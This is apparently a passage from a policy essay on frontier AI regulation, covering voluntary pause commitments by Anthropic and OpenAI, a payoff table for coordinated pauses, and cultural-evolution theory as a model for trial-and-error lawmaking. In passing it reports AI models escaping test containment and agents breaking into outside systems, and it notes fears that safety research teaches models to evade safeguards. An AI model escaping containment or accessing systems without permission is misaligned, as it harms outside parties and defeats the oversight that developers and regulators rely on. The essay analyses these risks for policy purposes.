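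Anthropic slowed down later and gave a different reason. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and said the delay wasn't a response to any incident. Tahiti Infos adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

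OpenAI restricted Astra in early August because of a capability threshold. Its later pauses mostly followed incidents in which test environments failed to contain models. Anthropic's delay followed neither an incident nor a threshold that it named. A law could use containment failures as triggers. For example, if an agent entered an outside system without permission, the developer would have to stop similar tests until an independent expert had approved the repair. Establishing that a break-in happened is much easier than measuring a time horizon of 40 hours. But the rule would take effect only after the first break-in, and it would depend on the developer noticing and reporting it.

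Anthropic has also adopted a rule that needs no capability test. It will wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. A fixed wait can't saturate, as a test does when models score near its maximum. But two weeks may be too short to find a hidden problem, and the wait is the same for a very dangerous model as for a mediocre one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a broader policy on the pace of research.

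### Competition and what a law would add

Voluntary triggers held up better than a cynic would have predicted. Anthropic introduced its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and both companies gave up some commercial advantage in 2026, Anthropic just days after its stock market debut. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic also reached one of its non-binding safety goals early by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters.

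Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the firmest promise, before it ever had to stop for lack of safeguards. Companies did pause later, but each could reverse its decision at any time. They may also have sacrificed less than it seemed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company with that shortage loses less by training more slowly. Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with competitors, but agreement looked difficult.

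A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Two developers have models near a danger threshold. If one or both pause, each gains 4 from the lower risk. A developer that pauses also loses 2 if its rival pauses too, or 10 if the rival carries on. A developer that carries on while its rival pauses gains another 5 in new business.

| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 6 | −6 |
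| Developer carries on | 9 | 0 |

Each developer does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses and each gets 0, when each would have got 6 if both had paused. A fine above 6 for carrying on makes pausing the better choice in every case. If each developer is sure that the other will pause, a fine above 3 is enough. Inspections that show each developer what the other is doing could therefore partly replace large fines.

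Version 3.0's promise to match careful competitors fits this game quite well, because two developers who made this promise and could check on each other would both pause. But Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. According to InfoCom, OpenAI similarly complains that it paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

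Skladany identifies three weaknesses in voluntary commitments: they don't bind every company, they carry no penalties, and they let private firms decide how much safety is enough. A statute could address all three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents these measures as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. However, thezvi thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate.

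Existing law adds little to the triggers. California can hold developers only to thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic also meets the state's requirement with a separate compliance document, so dropping the pledge from its scaling policy presumably broke no law. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would depend on an official's judgement at the time rather than a capability named in advance.

Copying Anthropic's 2023 policy into law would also have made some of the company's later corrections harder. The law would have locked in a trigger for self-copying models that Anthropic soon found too low, and preset tests that went out of date within about a year. Legislators could avoid this by letting a regulator replace a test quickly, after publishing its reasons, while requiring a new vote to weaken the safeguard. If the regulator found that no adequate test existed, the largest developers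 would have to apply the safeguard until one did.

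## Cultural evolution as a model for policy, and its limits

Letting a regulator replace an outdated test assumes that rules improve when people keep what works and discard the rest. Theorists of cultural evolution think many customs and institutions improved this way, often without anyone understanding them. Their theory is the most ambitious argument for regulating by trial and error. It also gives fairly clear conditions for trial and error to succeed, so people can check whether frontier AI meets them.

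### Knowledge that nobody designed

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. A cook who only boiled the root would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but her family could develop chronic poisoning years later. Families avoid this because cooks follow the whole recipe, even though the extra work has no obvious purpose and none of them could justify it.

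The economist Friedrich Hayek applied similar reasoning to law and markets. He thought rules such as those of property and contract spread because groups that followed them prospered and others copied them. He concluded that these rules draw on more experience than any planner could collect, and that legislators should hesitate before replacing them with their own designs. He accepted that inherited law sometimes reaches a dead end and needs legislation to correct it. Dickinson and Frazier's preference for judge-made law over AI statutes has much in common with his view.

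*On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution*, by the psychologist Donald Campbell (1975), describes cultural evolution as a process with three parts. People vary what they do, the more successful practices spread, and each generation keeps most of what it receives. Campbell called this "blind variation and systematic selective retention". In biology, "blind" means that a useful mutation is no more likely to appear when an organism needs it, as Mesoudi explains in *Cultural Evolution* (2011). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* entry notes that selection can act on anything that produces later copies resembling it, so the process doesn't require genes.

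Campbell thought cultural evolution could produce "a tradition wiser than any of the persons transmitting it". But people who keep customs without understanding them can't tell the useful ones from the useless ones, so they have to keep both. He also thought the case was easier to make for tools than for institutions. People can see when a spear fails, but a bad rule may survive for centuries because the society that has it is rich for other reasons.

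Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, describe Campbell's 1965 essay as one of the earliest and most influential applications of Darwin's theory to culture. After it appeared, they built mathematical models of how people choose whom to copy. A central result is that copying works well when the world changes slowly enough for old solutions to keep working. When the world changes faster, people do better by finding out for themselves, even though this takes more effort.

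### Campbell's experimenting government

In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) proposed that governments try new programmes, measure the effects, and then keep, change or drop each programme, rather than wait for centuries of blind selection. He thought the main obstacle was political. Officials usually promise that a reform will work, so an honest evaluation can embarrass them, and vague evidence is safer for them.

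His remedy was to commit to solving the problem instead of to a particular solution. An official would announce Policy A as a trial and promise to switch to Policy B if there was no significant improvement after five years. She could then admit that A had failed without losing her job. None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois names a second policy to switch to if the first one fails.

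Campbell used a campaign against speeding in Connecticut to show why policies are hard to evaluate. After traffic deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, the governor ordered an unusually severe crackdown. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But deaths had risen and fallen before, and a better year usually follows an exceptionally bad one. Campbell concluded that the crackdown probably helped, and that part of the fall would have happened anyway.

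California could repeat this mistake if legislators act in 2027 on the incidents of 2026. Suppose serious break-ins by AI agents average 20 a year but by chance reach 30 in the year before a new law. The count will probably fall back towards 20 even if the law does nothing. Legislators could also make the opposite error. If companies run twice as many agents the following year, break-ins could rise to 35 even if the law prevented many more. Break-ins per million hours of agent activity would be a fairer measure, but regulators would need companies to report those hours.

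Campbell advised studying a long run of earlier years and, if necessary, delaying the reform until a bad year had passed. This is sensible advice for road deaths, but regulators of frontier AI have hardly any earlier years to study, and a delay could be dangerous.

### Too few independent variants

Selection needs many variants, and Campbell doubted that it still worked well among nations. There are few major nations, and when one changes its policy, it changes the conditions in which the others' policies succeed or fail. An American decision about open-weight models, for example, would affect what a safety rule could achieve in Europe.

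The economist Robin Hanson has a different complaint, that countries' policies are too similar. In *The World Forager Elite*, he argues that influential people around the world talk until they reach a consensus, and that regulators then follow it because they would get far more blame if they departed from it and something went wrong. His examples include aviation, radio frequencies and human cloning. He also cites the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when health authorities that had planned to treat the virus like earlier ones quickly changed their minds together. As a result, he says, policies vary far more over time than from place to place, and governments try too few alternatives to find out what works best.

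In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture. Because people are now so rich, healthy and peaceful, he says, cultures rarely die out, which leaves little selection among those that remain.

Hanson exaggerates how uniform policy is. Sweden kept most of its schools, shops and restaurants open in 2020. Frontier AI regulation doesn't fit his account perfectly either, since the EU wrote one broad law, China wrote narrow rules about content and services, and American states required disclosure. His account fits the American states much better, because their three frontier AI laws are nearly identical.

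One of Hanson's readers suggested that countries might have similar rules because each had found good ones for itself. Campbell reasoned in a similar way. He noted that complex urban societies had arisen independently about half a dozen times, from Peru to China, and took this as evidence that selection had favoured common principles of organisation. But agreement is informative only if people reached it separately. Illinois copied its main definitions from California, so the fact that both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations is little more evidence for that threshold than California's choice alone.

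Early choices also matter more when everybody copies them. Hanson cites a colleague's point that only a few countries can use a new technology at first, so they set the standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere are reluctant to depart from them. California and the EU are now setting those early standards for frontier AI.

### Copying a law without copying what made it work

Campbell warned in 1969 that people who repeat a programme may leave out whatever produced its effects. This can happen even when a legislature copies another state's statute word for word. If California's reporting rule works because a few capable officials telephone companies and ask awkward questions, a state that copies only the statute will get the forms without the benefit, and comparing the two texts would not reveal why.

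Legislators also change what they copy. In *What is cultural evolution like?*, Nettle uses George Price's equation to divide the change in a trait's average into two parts. Selection depends on whether some variants get more copies than others, and transformation is the average change that people make while copying.

For example, suppose one state gives companies 15 days to report an incident and another gives them 3, an average of 9. Four more states then pass laws. Three copy the 3-day rule and one copies the 15-day rule, but each cuts two days from the deadline it copies. The new laws allow 1, 1, 1 and 13 days, an average of 4. Three days of the five-day fall come from selection, because more states copied the shorter deadline, and two come from transformation, because every state shortened the deadline it copied.

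This calculation would come out the same if the shorter deadline worked no better and three states copied it because a well-known governor had signed it. Selection produces useful knowledge only if results influence what people copy, and the record on frontier AI is poor. New York and Illinois acted before anyone could read an official summary of California's incident reports. China's ministries looked at the results of their pilots, but they often credited a policy with improvements that came from extra money or effort.

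A reader of Hanson's *Fear Change* similarly objected that a genetic mutation spreads slowly and faces many tests before it becomes common, while a new technology can reach nearly everyone almost at once, before its long-term consequences appear. A popular bill can spread in the same way. If five states adopt an untested audit rule in one year and it proves useless, there will be five laws to correct.

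### Failures that reach everyone

Trial and error also requires that other people survive the errors. If one village adopts a bad way of preparing manioc, its neighbours can see the harm and avoid the method. Even this can be difficult, because the harm takes years to appear, but at least it stays in the village.

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the world was losing this kind of protection. He wrote that industrial societies had coped with the disruption of new technology partly by spreading it over larger areas, but that the effects of technology were now approaching the size of the earth, leaving no more room. He was thinking mainly of nuclear weapons and climate control. Open-weight models present the same problem, since a model released in one state becomes available everywhere. Tests can also cause harm outside the company running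 them, as when a test at OpenAI damaged another company in July 2026.

Suppose 20 states each run one independent trial with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster affects only the state that caused it, each person faces a 1% risk. If a disaster in any state reaches everyone, each person faces a risk of about 18%, because the chance that all 20 trials avoid disaster is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Trials in other states therefore give people more knowledge at no extra risk only if failures stay local.

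To keep the total risk across 20 trials at 1%, each trial would need a risk of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Experience couldn't confirm that the risk was this low. Even at the original 1% per trial, all 20 would go well about four times out of five, and officials might conclude that their methods were safe.

The 18% figure depends on the trials being independent. If all 20 used the same model, and a disaster depended on one hidden flaw in it, they would probably succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one disaster could be close to 1%. Officials could also lower the risk by stopping after a near miss in, say, the third trial. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the trials, which might prevent worse disasters later, and what companies would do without them. If companies would release the same models anyway, cancelling the trials would remove the supervision without removing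 the danger.

Most regulatory trials are much less risky than this. Changing a reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 in one state can waste money and annoy companies, but it seems very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The danger is greater when a trial tests a weaker limit on releasing or running a dangerous model. Governments can therefore experiment much more freely with how they collect information than with what they allow developers to do.

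### When the environment changes faster than the rules

Campbell thought evolved wisdom was always "wisdom about past worlds". His example was military patriotism. Groups everywhere had developed it, presumably because it helped them survive, but he thought modern weapons had made it dangerous.

People cope only partly with such changes. *The experimental evolution of human culture* reports an experiment that placed 4,800 people in simulated populations whose environment changed. Participants did some sensible things, such as adopting behaviours that were becoming more common. Their performance still fell significantly after a change, and many made the drop worse by conforming to the majority. States that copy an established AI law could be in the same position, though legislators have more time to think than participants in an online study.

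The table shows how much a capability would grow between reviews of a law, if it doubled every four months or every seven.

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | About 35 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | About 380 times |

At the faster rate, capability doubles nine times in a three-year cycle, so reviewers would be assessing how a rule had worked on models with 1/512th of the capability of current ones. The first full evaluation of the EU's AI Act comes five years after the Act's start, though the EU has already shown that it can change the Act sooner. Over those five years, a three-month difference in the estimated doubling time changes projected capability by a factor of more than 80.

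These figures don't measure danger. A model that can handle tasks 512 times as long isn't 512 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and models might become dangerous after only two doublings. Growth could also slow down. Some rules depend little on capability. A duty to report break-ins may still make sense after nine doublings, though a specific test of hacking skill probably won't. Officials can also learn from incidents without waiting for a formal review.

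Von Neumann saw the same difficulty in nuclear weapons, where he feared that even minor inventions could be decisive before anyone had time to devise a specific countermeasure. A regulator that conducts reviews every six months would be better placed than one that does so every three years, but only if useful evidence arrived within six months.

### Designed rules, borrowed prestige and survival

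Even if all these conditions held, laws would differ from genes because people design them. Nettle, a behavioural scientist, tests the analogy on his local cross-country league, which is about 120 years old. Its early races were pursuits in which a pack stayed together until a final sprint. The organisers later switched to ordinary racing and added handicaps for the fastest runners and divisions for the teams. The rules fit the members' needs remarkably well, even though the league has never had a rival in the region. After each season, a committee discusses what went well and what people complained about, then changes the rules.

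So an institution can improve without competing variants if its members notice problems and can reason about them. Congress therefore doesn't need fifty different frontier AI laws before it can write a sensible one. But AI regulators lack two advantages that the league has. Every runner sees how the league's rules work, and a bad handicap does little harm.

Nettle also describes experiments in which one person learns a story or a rhythm, the next learns it from that person, and so on in a chain. Each version has exactly one successor, so no selection is possible. The material still becomes more regular within about half a dozen steps, because people reshape it to suit the way they think. California's sequence of frontier AI bills looks more like this chain than like a population of competing laws. SB 1047 led to SB 53, and legislators changed the text at each step in response to a governor,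 a lobby or a new concern.

Bagg (2017) makes a more general criticism in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* He accepts, for the sake of argument, that every social practice is an adaptation, meaning that it exists because something about it helped it spread, but he asks what a researcher gains from knowing this. A biologist studying animals can start with a short list of pressures, such as finding food and avoiding predators. A human practice can spread because it helps groups win wars, looks prestigious, appeals to people or is already common. These pressures can work against each other, and researchers can rarely run controlled experiments to separate them.

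For example, cultural evolution theory predicts that people will copy prestigious practices, but it doesn't explain why a particular practice is prestigious. Applied to AI, it would predict that states copy California. They might do so because of California's results, its expertise, its large technology industry or the convenience of a ready-made bill. To find out which, a researcher would have to interview legislators and read drafts, as political scientists already do.

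Bagg seems right that the theory gives legislators little help in choosing a rule. It is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong, and he thinks these warnings are its best lessons. A practice can spread without benefiting society, or even anyone, so its success shows only that something helped it spread.

Frontier AI laws offer a plausible example. SB 53 makes vague promises legally safer than precise ones, so vague frameworks could become the standard even though they benefit nobody outside the companies. Congress kept renewing the ban on taxing internet access and eventually made it permanent, although a study had already found no significant effect on broadband use. Power also affects which rules survive. Utah's frontier AI bill, for example, failed after the White House attacked it.

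Hayek's defenders can reply that they distrust legislatures because Congress can protect a law from failure. Such a law has never faced competition between groups, which is a harsher test than a committee vote. But competition can also reward harmful behaviour. A developer that skips a month of safety testing may win customers from a more careful rival, and other developers may then do the same.

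Bagg thinks moral persuasion usually fails in such cases. If a harmful practice brings an advantage, somebody will eventually try it, even if most people refuse. He would change the conditions so that the practice no longer brings an advantage. The fine in the earlier game between two developers does this by making pausing the better choice. This is a good argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, and it doesn't depend on anyone running hundreds of trials.

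### Experiments that are faster than selection

The best reply is that governments can experiment deliberately and much faster than customs evolve. City Journal's *What Social Science Does and Doesn't Know* cites the naval surgeon James Lind, who compared treatments for scurvy in the eighteenth century. Lind knew nothing about vitamin C, but he found in a controlled trial that citrus fruit helped. Like the Tukanoan cook, he didn't need to understand why his method worked, and he got his answer without waiting generations.

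A trial of this kind works only if the groups are otherwise alike, which is harder to ensure as the number of possible causes grows. Scurvy had one main cause, but the safety of a frontier model may depend on its training, its users, the company's staff and what competitors are doing. With only a few developers, a regulator can't average out those differences.

Regulators can still test parts of a policy this way. If one state tried eight methods of auditing a model in turn, with a review every three years, it would need 24 years. Eight states could try them all in three years, though differences between the states and their companies would confuse the comparison. A contained trial with planted weaknesses, like the one suggested earlier for sandboxes, could compare all eight within a few months. It would have many variants and a clear measure of success, and its failures would harm nobody.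 It wouldn't show how a company behaves when an audit threatens a profitable launch, so a regulator would still need to monitor the winning method in use.

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney (2026) wants something like this for institutions as a whole. He leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that plans to fund such work. He doubts that any master plan will settle the problem of AI, partly because experts keep changing their minds. Two or three years earlier, he says, people in AI safety broadly agreed that developers should include safety research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted from them. Many now fear that the same research teaches models to evade safeguards. If they are right, a law requiring the earlier practice would have locked in a mistake.

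Watney's title comes from von Neumann, who rejected more sweeping answers in favor of "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". Von Neumann thought banning dangerous technologies wouldn't work because their useful and harmful sides were too closely connected, and that abolishing war was desirable but unlikely. Watney thinks events largely supported this view. Governments went on to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. They also made serious mistakes, and took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban atmospheric nuclear tests.

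The nuclear record is less reassuring than von Neumann's phrase suggests. As Watney acknowledges, the whole system twice depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. People who survive such a period may overrate the methods they used. Small decisions can also be wrong, and the phrase gives no way to identify the wrong ones in time.

Watney proposes building institutions that learn faster. He thinks there may not be time for a decade of trial and error, so governments and private groups may have to compress it into a few years. They could give two or three organisations the same mission to pursue in different ways, as the US military research agency DARPA does with rival technologies. They could also build a technical body quickly outside government and attach it to an agency later. He also wants an independent board to investigate AI accidents and near misses, and a laboratory that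 spends heavily on testing, under controlled conditions, how dangerous the strongest models can be. For comparison, he estimates that the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do its assigned work for about $84 million a year.

Several of these proposals address conditions that frontier AI does not currently meet. Rival organisations would add variety. An accident board would help people choose which practices to copy based on their results. A controlled laboratory would contain some failures, and its early warnings would give officials more time. Watney leaves open who would judge between the rivals, which matters because a funder or minister could keep the best-connected one. Campbell's solution would be to publish the measures of success before the organisations start.

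Better institutions could shorten only some of the waiting. An accident board might take six weeks instead of a year to explain a break-in, and legislators might vote sooner. But auditors would still need time to train, courts would still need time to decide cases, and nobody can make rare events happen sooner. If these changes cut a three-year cycle to one year, a capability that doubles every four months would still grow eightfold between decisions.

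Watney also doesn't want every step to be small. He expects Congress to do little for long periods and then a great deal in a crisis, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. If evidence of danger arrives quickly, he thinks people should be ready to support measures that would look radical today. He wants experts to prepare detailed proposals in advance, because legislators in a crisis will use whatever proposals are available.

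That would give legislators more variants to choose from, but they would be choosing under pressure, and a proposal that is ready may not work. Proposals should therefore be tested before a crisis. Officials could, for example, rehearse an emergency shutdown order with a few developers. If the rehearsal showed that a company took nine days to stop every copy of a model, officials could fix that problem before they had to rely on the order.
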